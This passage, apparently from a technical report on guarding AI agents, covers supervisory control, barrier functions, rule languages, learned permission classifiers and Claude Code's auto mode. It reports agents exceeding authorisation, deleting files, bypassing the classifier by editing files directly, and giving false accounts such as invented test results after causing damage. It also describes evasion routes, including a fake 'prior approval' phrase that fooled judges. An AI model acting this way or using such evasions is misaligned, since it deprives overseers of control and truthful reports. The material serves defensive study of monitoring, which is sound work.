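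That rule is safe but awkward, because the pipeline will now load version 1 even though the agent has found a real mistake in it. Cancelling the timer would be better, but the standard theory only covers preventing events. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) adds events that a supervisor can force to happen ahead of others. If the supervisor can always cancel the timer before it runs out, state 4 is no longer a trap.

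The cancellation has to arrive in time, though. If it takes two seconds and the agent submits version 2 one second before 2 a.m., the timer fires first. *Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Automata Using Forcible Events* (2021) covers this case by also counting a state as bad if the passage of time alone leads from it to a bad state and the supervisor can't force an event before then.

A simpler repair is to bind the approval to the exact version by running the hash check from the hazard analysis when the tool loads a version. In state 4 the timer still runs out, but the hashes differ, so the tool loads nothing and version 2 waits for its own approval. Because the timer no longer leads to the forbidden state, states 3 and 4 become permitted and the agent can submit corrections at any time.

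A matching hash doesn't prevent someone from using an old approval twice. Suppose version 1 turns out to be faulty after a week and the engineer reinstalls the previous program. If the agent asks to load version 1 again, its hash still matches the approval. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, solve this by treating each approval as a token that a deployment uses up. For each version, the number of unused tokens is

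initial approvals + approvals given − deployments ≥ 0

Their software blocks any deployment that would take this number below zero, so loading version 1 a second time requires a second approval. An approval flag would not enforce this, because a program can read the flag any number of times.

Gu and Zhu compared the token check with no check and with a classifier that looked for planted instructions. They used a scripted agent that sometimes proposed steps too early and sometimes followed a planted instruction to deploy at once. With no check, about 15% of the runs without a planted instruction ended in an unapproved deployment. The classifier did no better in those runs, because no planted instruction had caused the early requests. With the token check there were no unapproved deployments, which follows from the design, since a deployment can't start without a token. Because the agent was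 scripted, the comparison doesn't show how often a real language model would make such requests.

Conditions can also change after a deployment has started. In Gu and Zhu's example, an incident may freeze all releases while the infrastructure is still rolling out a new version, and nothing can stop the rollout from finishing. The backward calculation therefore forbids every state with a rollout under way, so the supervisor can never let one start. Gu and Zhu solved the problem by splitting the release in two. The rollout now ends in a staging area, and a separate command, which the supervisor can refuse, makes the new version live. The supervisor then had to exclude only two of the 32 states, those in which a release had gone live during a freeze.

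The least restrictive supervisor may still cause the most refusals, because an agent can repeat a request after each one. Gu and Zhu calculated the effect for an agent that, after its tests have run, asks to deploy 90% of the time instead of running the security scan. Allowing the tests and the scan in either order adds about 4.4 refusals per run on average, compared with 1.2 when the supervisor requires the scan first. Requiring the scan first causes fewer refusals whenever the agent makes the premature request more than about 72% of the time. Gu and Zhu assumed these request rates and did not measure them on a real agent.

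### Barrier functions for continuous quantities

The level in a tank changes smoothly, so a list of states and events describes it poorly. Control engineers can instead use a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number h that is zero or more in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones. With a limit of 950 litres, a natural choice is h = 950 − level, the number of litres that can still be added.

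Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use such functions to limit what a controller may do, so that a system that starts in the permitted set stays there. A common form of the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. Even at the fastest permitted rate, h falls as h(0)e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without crossing it.

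If nothing leaves the tank, h, the room left below 950 litres, falls at the rate of the inflow, so the inflow may be at most αh. With α = 0.1 per second and 900 litres in the tank, h is 50 litres and the limit is 5 litres a second. The pump can run at 10 litres a second until the level reaches 850 litres, then must slow to 2 litres a second by 930 litres and stop at 950 litres.

A gate can apply this limit to each command from the agent. At 900 litres, it would pass a request for 3 litres a second unchanged and reduce a larger request from 8 to 5. Ames and colleagues build the safety condition into an optimisation that the controller solves repeatedly while the system runs, so the controller can pursue its performance goals as far as that condition allows.

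A larger α lets the pump run fast for longer. With α = 0.5, it could continue at 10 litres a second until the volume reached 930 litres, but it would then have to slow down much more sharply. The simple formula assumes the flow changes as soon as the controller orders it, which isn't true of a valve that takes five seconds to close. The designer has to include the valve's position in the state or leave a margin for the delay.

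If no convenient formula exists, a gate can simulate the effect of each command before allowing it. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tests this on a simulated distillation plant, where a language model proposes new setpoints. Two setpoints can look reasonable together and still make the plant unsafe a few control cycles later. Before passing on a proposal, the gate runs a copy of the simulation 30 minutes ahead and checks nine constraints.

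In one set of tests, 534 of the gate's 590 interventions concerned proposals at a safety limit. Because the gate evaluated one proposal at a time, it missed the start of some gradual problems and intervened only near the end. It also sometimes kept the plant within its limits without restoring normal production. A 30-minute look-ahead can miss anything that goes wrong later.

### The time budget and human override

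For a single limit such as the tank's, the designer can add up the delays directly. The program reads the level once a second, the valve takes five seconds to close, and the sensor may be wrong by 10 litres. In the worst case, the pump keeps delivering 10 litres a second until the valve is fully shut.

| Item | Litres |
|---|---|
| Limit | 950 |
| Sensor error | −10 |
| Wait for the next reading: 1 second at 10 litres a second | −10 |
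| Valve closing: 5 seconds at 10 litres a second | −50 |
| **Latest level reading at which the program can order the valve to close** | **880** |
| Extra time for a person: 20 seconds at 10 litres a second | −200 |
| **Latest level reading at which a person must start to respond** | **680** |

The existing interlock trips at 900 litres, which is too late for the new limit. With the same delays, the level could reach 970 litres before the flow stopped. The tank would not overflow, but the liquid would take up part of the room left for foam. The plant would have to lower the trip point to 880 litres or restrict the inflow to about 6.6 litres a second when the tank is nearly full.

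The result is worse for the operator because the new product needs 850 litres, so every normal fill passes 680 litres with nothing unusual to see. She would have to interrupt every fill to be sure of stopping the bad one. The first clear sign of trouble is a level that keeps rising after 850 litres. If an alarm sounds then, 90 litres remain after allowing for sensor error, or nine seconds at full flow. Sampling and closing the valve take six seconds, which leaves her three to notice the alarm, understand it and press the button.

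At 2 litres a second, the same 90 litres last 45 seconds. Sampling and closing the valve take six seconds, which leaves the operator 39, nearly twice what she needs. A leak of one litre a minute would give her an hour and a half, enough time to walk to a hand valve.

A human override can be the main protection only if a person can respond in the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the last moment when a command can still prevent the forbidden state. The designer should assume a slow or busy operator, since people often take longer than expected to notice a problem. If there is too little time, an automatic interlock has to prevent the forbidden state. A stop button is still useful for problems that develop slowly, but the designer can't count on it to prevent a fast overflow.

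The same reasoning applies to changes in engineering data. An agent can delete the only backup in well under a second, too fast for anyone watching to stop it. The engineer has more time at the approval point, because the pipeline waits for her decision. But if the pipeline treats an hour of silence as consent, it can release the change before she has read it.

When automation acts too fast for people to intervene, people can often still repair the result, but they need a previous state to return to and tools that keep working during the failure.

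### The AWS outage of October 2025

A large outage at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows how an outdated check can cause damage that people have to repair. Late on 19 October 2025, customers in its Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintained DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to look up network addresses.

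One program, the Planner, regularly produced new plans that assigned traffic to the available servers. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, worked independently to apply the plans, so that one could fail without stopping updates. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. The failure then unfolded in four steps:

1. One Enactor passed this check but ran into unusually long delays while it applied its plan.
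2. The Planner kept producing new plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the active one.

All network addresses for the regional service disappeared at once. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so operators had to correct it by hand.

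Like the approval flag in the release queue, the delayed Enactor's check was correct at first, but other events made it wrong before the plan took effect. Each update was a transaction, so the Enactor replaced either the whole plan or none of it, but this didn't ensure that the replacement was newer. Comparing the plans again in the same transaction would probably have stopped the old one. A rule against deleting the active plan might also have limited the damage, since outdated addresses are often better than none.

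People had no time to prevent the loss, because the addresses disappeared as soon as the clean-up deleted the plan. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had also repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the DNS information at 2:25, two hours and 37 minutes after the failure began.

Other services took longer to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had a backlog too large to clear, and AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted selected machines. Later that morning they switched off an automatic failover that was removing working load balancers from service. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m. on 20 October.

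AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans. The software contained no AI agents, and each component worked as its programmers intended. A pipeline with several agents could fail in the same way if one checks a plan, waits, and applies it after another has applied a newer one.

### Wrong models, hidden states and large systems

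A backward calculation is reliable only if its list of uncontrollable events is correct. Before settling on their final model, Gu and Zhu tried a version in which the supervisor could stop a rollout from finishing. That change alone made the original one-step release appear safe, and the calculation kept 28 of 30 states. In reality, the infrastructure finishes the rollout by itself, so a safe supervisor cannot allow it to start.

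The model must also match the running system, and Gu and Zhu give examples of how it can fail to. The initial state may contain an approval that nobody gave, or the software may mistake a command to delete the production database for one that deletes a test copy. An agent may also bypass the supervisor by calling the deployment service directly. In each case the proof remains valid for the model while the real system enters a forbidden state.

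Barrier functions have similar problems. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that when a system is disturbed, the controller may only be able to keep it within a larger set of states than the designer intended. For example, suppose the inlet valve lets in one litre a second more than the controller orders, and the controller can also drain the tank. With α = 0.1, the level could rise to 960 litres, where draining one litre a second balances the excess inflow. Without a drain, the level would keep rising.

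The supervisor may also be unable to determine which state the system is in. If the level sensor might be stuck at 400 litres, the tank could hold any amount, and the only safe choice is to act as if it were nearly full. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that when a supervisor can't observe some events, there may no longer be a single least restrictive solution. The calculation can also become too slow to be practical, because it has to cover every state consistent with the supervisor's observations. Better sensors may help more than better algorithms in these cases.

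The number of combined states is a problem even when every event is visible. Ten machines with five states each have 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combined states. Wonham and colleagues describe attempts to divide the work among several smaller supervisors, but these can block one another, and checking that they don't may require the same huge calculation. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (Claessen, Kilhamn and colleagues, 2017) adapts a method from software verification and describes it as one possible part of a solution. Some rules avoid the problem entirely. Gu and Zhu's token count, for instance, works for any number of approvals without listing the states.

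The backward calculation also ignores probability. It excludes any state from which an uncontrollable event could lead to a forbidden one, even if that event happens once in a thousand years. If the calculation included every conceivable failure, it could leave a plant with nothing it is allowed to do. *ProbGuard* (2025) models an AI agent and its surroundings as a system with a probability for each move between states, so a monitor can intervene when the risk of a violation becomes too high. Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable and estimate the probabilities. The probabilities of rare events are the hardest to estimate because there are few examples to learn from.

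## Which constraints an automated check can enforce

When the agent on the tank line requests a program load, the gate must process the request before the load takes effect, using only the request and the log of earlier actions. Computer scientists have worked out which requirements such a check can enforce. These depend on whether the check can do anything besides refuse an action, and whether it can detect with certainty that an action breaks a rule.

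### Halting a program and holding back its actions

Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a running program and halt it when its next step would break a rule. He proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, because at any moment a monitor has seen only a finite beginning of the execution. If a requirement is not a safety property, some execution violates it even though every finite beginning of that execution could still continue into a permitted one. The monitor must then either let the violation through or also halt a permitted execution that starts the same way. Such a monitor therefore cannot enforce the requirement that every fill eventually reach its setpoint.

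Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) extended the monitor to an edit automaton, which can also hold back an action and insert it later. This lets it enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". This requirement has no bad prefixes, because the confirmation may still come. An edit automaton enforces it by holding each payment in a buffer until the program issues the confirmation, so a payment that is never confirmed is never sent.

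This works only if the payment can wait. An agent usually reads the result of one tool call before choosing the next, and a confirmation that must quote the bank's reference number can't be written until the money has moved. Ray considers a gate that must decide immediately whether to allow an irreversible payment. Such a gate can't enforce the requirement without also blocking proper payments, because the confirmation may never follow a payment it allows.

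The rule "every new program eventually gets a test fill with water" has the same problem on the tank line. The new program must be loaded before the test fill, because a fill on the old program would not test the new one. Adding a deadline would turn the rule into a safety property, but a gate that can only refuse actions can neither make the agent run the test nor keep the deadline from passing. The engineers can get most of what they want by instead having the gate refuse every production fill until the new program has passed its test fill.

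Blocking an action is easier when software can undo it completely. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval methods for coding agents in a test environment that rolls back any command the approver blocks. Rolling back changes is practical for files in a container, but it would not return spilled product to a tank.

### What an exact gate can enforce

Ray calls a gate sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. He calls it transparent if it never blocks or changes a proposal in a sequence that complies with the policy. A gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything, so the useful question is which policies a gate can enforce while being both.

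An automated check can enforce only safety properties whose bad prefixes a program can recognise, and only if the gate receives correct information about everything the rule depends on. The gate records what has happened so far, checks each proposed action against that record, and refuses exactly those actions that would complete a bad prefix.

The record can often be very small. Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. One of its policies caps the total money sent to each recipient per day. If the assistant has already sent s to someone today and the cap is c, the gate refuses a new transfer of v when s + v > c, and otherwise adds v to s. Another policy forbids sending anything after the user withdraws access, which requires recording only a single yes-or-no flag. The gate can enforce both policies exactly. The assistant must also never email personal data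 to anyone outside an approved list, but a counter or flag can't determine whether a message contains personal data.

A gate that can substitute actions can enforce the same policies as one that can only block them, but its refusals can be less disruptive. If it cuts a requested inflow from 8 litres a second to 5, the fill continues, whereas a block would stop it.

Someone who writes many rules may also want to check that each one can block something, since a mistake could keep a rule from ever applying. Ray shows that no program can do this check in general once the rules use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. Such rules can imitate any computer program, so the check would have to determine whether that program ever halts, which is undecidable. The check is possible, though sometimes slow, for rules whose counters only rise and are each compared with a fixed limit.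 Spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions all fit this form, so rule writers lose little by keeping to it.

### Writing rules for an agent

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. For instance, when an agent is about to make a financial transaction and the amount exceeds a threshold, the software asks the user to confirm. A rule can also require the agent to re-examine its action. The developers applied the language to agents that run code, robots and similar embodied agents, and self-driving cars.

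Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules concern the order of actions and the data behind them. In one of their examples, a shop's customer service agent must look up a customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer. The rule that the deployment tool may load a program only after a successful trial restore could look like this in the same notation:

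```
before(
  load_program(plc=p, version=v), True,
  f: trial_restore(source=p),
  output(f) == "all values match"
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the action the rule controls, and "True" means the rule applies to every such load. The remaining lines require that an earlier trial restore of the same controller's backup reported matching values. An AgentSpec-style version would use the load as its trigger, the absence of a successful trial restore as its condition, and blocking the load as its enforcement.

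Agent-C checks the rules while the language model is still writing the tool call. It reads the partial call, looks up any data the rules need, and checks for violations with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back, penalizes the rejected continuation, and has the model generate a different one. Control this fine requires the model's probabilities for every possible next word fragment. Commercial providers do not release these, so for their models Agent-C regenerates larger pieces of the call.

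*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules as logical formulas over the log of tool calls. One airline rule requires every cancellation to follow a check on the same reservation that returned "no flights flown". Soteria can also trace where a value came from. Another rule requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot invent one. On the tank line, a similar rule could require any setpoint the agent writes to come from the recipe database. That rule would not catch an agent that looked up the right recipe and then miscalculated.

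### What "100% conformance" covers

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Open-weight models gained more. The table also includes DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge the agent against written policies.

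| Guardrail | Conformance, average of open models | Shop tasks completed, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also complied with the policy, so part of the gain may come from tasks the agent previously finished by breaking a rule. They also compare their own system with competing ones. They attribute AgentSpec's shortfall partly to its language, which cannot refer to the data that the tools read and change. Enforcing a rule such as "refund only to the original payment method" needs that data, because the payment method may never appear in the log of calls.

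He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. Conformance was 100% for every model, compared with at most 93% for the other methods. Conformance here means meeting the rules and tool conditions they wrote for Soteria. The runtime monitor blocks any call that would violate one, so a working monitor scores 100% by design. The result is good evidence that the software works as its developers intended, but not that the rules are complete or correct.

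The tank rule above has such a gap. A trial restore from last month would satisfy it even if the plant staff had changed the setpoints since, so an agent could follow the rule and still destroy the only copy of the current values. The engineers would need to add a condition that the backup be newer than the last change.

The claim also depends on what the log contains. He and colleagues went through each policy clause by clause, looking only for rules that govern data changes and that a monitor can check from tool calls. An agent that gives a customer wrong advice about a refund may break no such rule. Tool results also have to be accurate. If the trial restore reports "all values match" without comparing anything, the gate will allow the load. Soteria reduces this risk by checking each result against what the tool is supposed to guarantee and aborting the run if they don't match.

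Both groups use language models to turn written policies into rules. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can do this for Agent-C. He and colleagues had a model draft the rules, then checked them by hand and added the ones it had missed. The manual check matters because, on the benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, most translations lost the original meaning. A monitor enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one, and an agent evaluated against the same mistranslation will still score 100%.

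### Misses and false blocks

When a rule depends on meaning, such as whether a file reveals a recipe, the gate has to rely on a judge that can make mistakes. The judge is often a language model that gives each proposal a risk score, and the gate blocks any proposal that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer violations through but blocks more acceptable proposals.

Ray applies a 1933 result by the statisticians Neyman and Pearson. For any miss rate the designers will tolerate, the available information limits how low any method can push the false-block rate. The best method ranks proposals by how many times more common their evidence is among violations than among permitted actions, and blocks the highest-ranked ones. Combining several judges or adding a wrapper cannot beat this limit if they all use the same information. More information can lower the limit, though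 a particular judge may use that information badly.

Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a gate misses a share β of violations, and an agent attempts H violations with independent outcomes, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, this is about 64%.

Ray measured the trade-off for 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. Ninety-seven were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. He used some of the attackers' goals to choose each judge's threshold and the rest to test it. With a target miss rate of 5%, every judge blocked everything because there were too few examples of violations to justify a less cautious threshold. With a target of 10%, the judge based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. With a target of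 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, but this estimate was uncertain enough that the true rate could have been above the target.

Ray gave these judges only the instruction, without the tool call or the conversation before it, so a gate in a real pipeline might do better. In a second experiment, he added to each of the 35 violations a short phrase claiming prior approval from an administrator. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of eight of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The phrase has no effect on a spending cap or a hash check, because neither depends on the text.

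Ray also gives a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the average risk below a target. The guarantee holds only if the violations used for calibration resemble those the gate later receives. An attacker who rewords requests breaks that assumption. The designers would then need a proven limit on how much rewording can raise the miss rate, which Ray's experiments do not provide.

### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

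Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a learned judge of this kind for everyday work in its auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users had been approving 93% of the agent's requests and that many had stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier based on a language model makes most of these decisions instead.

The software first sorts each action into one of three groups. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately, as do actions the user has already allowed in the settings. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because the user can review those edits through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, access to websites and changes to files outside the project.

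The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at recognising actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

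Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | False blocks, ordinary work | Misses, real cases | Misses, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false blocks but cannot reduce misses. It cuts false blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give the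 agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to decide. In sessions without a user interface, it ends the process instead. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

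According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has nevertheless been the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, though users can choose another mode with a command-line flag or in their settings.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate. They wrote 128 requests for four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake would do. Each request had a fixed list of items the agent was allowed to touch.

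The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them (81.0%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%).

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two jobs with nearly identical names and different owners. Telling such targets apart requires the kind of judgement about consent that Anthropic had already identified as the classifier's weak point. Ji and colleagues say the two rates are not directly comparable.

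The rest comes from actions the classifier never received. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes by editing files in the project folder, and 51 of those were unauthorised. When it could not find the usual command for removing stored files, it edited the file that listed them, with the same effect. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-block rate 31.9%. The file-removal job accounts for 78 of the 115 total misses. Without it, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or about 64%.

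The test is limited as evidence about ordinary use. Agents may edit such files less often in workplaces where the usual commands are available. A language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has released newer models since the test. Still, the results conflict with some of Anthropic's examples. Anthropic lists the deletion of branches after a vague request as something auto mode would block, but in the test auto mode missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions on branches.

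The unchecked edits would matter on the tank line, where the setpoint table and the interlock limit are both in project files. Auto mode would let the agent raise the limit to 1,000 litres without a classifier check. That is acceptable if the agent is editing a copy that an engineer will review, but it would be dangerous if the controller read its limits directly from the project files.

Auto mode appears to do better against planted instructions. Willison (2026) quotes a test of 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen beforehand, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. He asks for more independent confirmation. Because the 720 attempts repeat the same 72 scenarios, they are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack than 720 different scenarios would be. They also don't address the problem in Ji and colleagues' test, where the agent took a vague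 request too far without being attacked.

### From blocked actions to finished tasks

In the same stress test, the agent finished a job without touching anything it shouldn't only slightly more often with auto mode (32.8%) than with no permission checks (29.7%). A gate can block a bad action, but the agent still chooses what to try next, and that may be no better.

Ray studied this by running an agent based on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions. He did 949 runs with no gate and 949 with each of two gates, which used different judges and thresholds.

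| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Lenient, 7B judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Strict, 3B judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. No attack succeeded in the 560 office tasks even without a gate, but the strict gate reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate's effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

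Blocking also changes what the agent proposes next. Ray repeated 389 of the tasks with and without each gate and compared the outcomes in pairs. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can lead the agent to take other actions that allow a different attack to succeed. Some of these cases may be random variation, because even without a gate, the number of successful attacks on these tasks changed from 45 in the first experiment to 38 in the repeat.

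Ray's theoretical argument does not depend on those counts. Two agents can produce identical logs until a gate blocks them, after which one stops harmlessly and the other proposes a new violation. The first needs only one block and the second may need more, but nobody could tell them apart using logs recorded without a gate. Designers therefore have to test a gate with the agent running behind it. Ray can calculate the best gate only when he knows how the agent will respond to each of the gate's decisions. He knows this for a two-step model but not for AgentDojo.

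A correct block can also leave the work half done. Suppose the agent has already loaded a new setpoint table when the gate blocks the matching program. The line now runs a mixture of old and new files that nobody approved. Soteria is meant to prevent this by checking a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. The agent writes the plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them, and a verification program checks that every tool call is valid, that the plan can't get stuck and that no path through it breaks a rule. If verification fails, the agent repairs the plan, up to a fixed number of times. If a step is blocked during the work, the agent can consult the plan for another permitted route.

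With this method, Soteria's task completion rate was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, depending on the model and the benchmark. The plan doesn't guarantee success, because Soteria proceeds with a partly verified plan when it can't get a full proof, and the agent may depart from the plan. The monitor still blocks violations in those cases, but the agent may have to work out for itself how to finish the task.

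Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much a gate that refuses invalid steps adds to keeping the agent informed. Their agents worked through simulated procurement projects in which they had to carry out each requested step once, in a valid order, while the user cancelled some steps and asked for others to be redone. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, answering without extended reasoning, handled 38% of projects without error when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn raised it to 84%. Adding the gate raised it to 98%. In one project, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then carried it out again.

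A gate suits procurement projects unusually well. A trivial program that attempted every request scored 99% behind the same gate, so nearly all the difficulty lay in knowing what to refuse. On a set of airline tasks, the gate raised the large model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a smaller model, which rarely broke the rules and failed for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues also used PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to act. The gate in that test enforced a language model's reading of the text, and the smaller agent did worse than with the conversation alone.

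## Where the check is placed in the system

The hazard analysis of the tank line led to a rule that a restorable copy of the plant data must always exist. Engineers can put this rule in the agent's instructions, in a filter on its commands, in the permissions of its credential (the password, key or token that identifies it to other systems), in a check on its planned changes, in the storage system or in the hardware. Where the check is placed affects what information it has and which actions it can block.

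| Place | What it observes | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | The conversation, as far as the model still has it | Nothing by force, though bad proposals become rarer | The model ignores the rule or no longer has it |
| Filter on command text | The command before it runs | Commands that match a known pattern | A different command has the same effect, or an ordinary one has a hidden effect |
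| Permissions of a credential | Who is asking for which operation on which resource | Every request outside the permitted range, however the agent words it | The permissions are too broad, or the agent finds another credential |
| Policy check on a planned change | A list of what a tool is about to create, change or delete | Any listed change that breaks a written rule | Someone makes the change another way, or the list omits a side effect |
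| Storage layer | Every read, write and deletion | Loss of stored data | It preserves useless files as well as good ones, and has no control over effects elsewhere |
| Hardware interlock | A physical quantity or the position of a switch | A movement or a write, whatever the software orders | A part sticks, or someone wires around it |

The backup rule requires the copy to be newer than the last change and to pass a trial restore. A check on the agent's actions can keep the agent from breaking this rule, but it can't guarantee that the rule always holds, because a disk can fail while no agent is running.

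### Instructions and command filters

The easiest option is to tell the agent never to delete the last backup. This probably prevents some mistakes, but nothing else blocks the deletion if the agent doesn't comply.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, to learn how such failures happen. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97), OpenAI's Codex (61) and Cursor (37). Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports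 by hand to define their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

The following percentages for the 207 incidents and attacks exclude reports that didn't give the relevant detail. Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as keys (13%). The damage was unrecoverable in 40% of cases, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

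After causing damage, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. An engineer on the tank line therefore can't rely on the agent to report that it has overwritten a backup.

Zhong and colleagues traced the causes to the model, the user and the harness (the software that runs the model's tool calls). Many reports involved several causes, so the counts overlap.

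| Source of the failure | Reports | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 of 290 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), obedience to an attacker's planted text (21) |
| Harness | 218 of 290 | Failed safeguards (147), rigid access rules (130) |
| User | 105 of 290 | Automatic approval of everything (80), approval requests that did not show the effect (31) |

In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's input while condensing a long conversation. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was missing from its input.

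Command filters have a different weakness, which is that the text of a command does not determine its effect. Agents do much of their work through the shell, a program that runs typed commands. Many harnesses compare each command with a list of patterns, then allow it, block it or ask the user. Many different commands can delete the same file, so a list of forbidden ones is never complete. A familiar command can also do very different things depending on its settings and the files it reads. For example, a command to build a project looks the same whether or not someone has hidden a harmful step in the build script. A learned classifier such as the one in auto mode may infer more from the context, but it doesn't observe the effect either.

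This weakness contributed to 52 reports. In 77, the harness protected files only from its own editing tools, so shell commands could still reach them.

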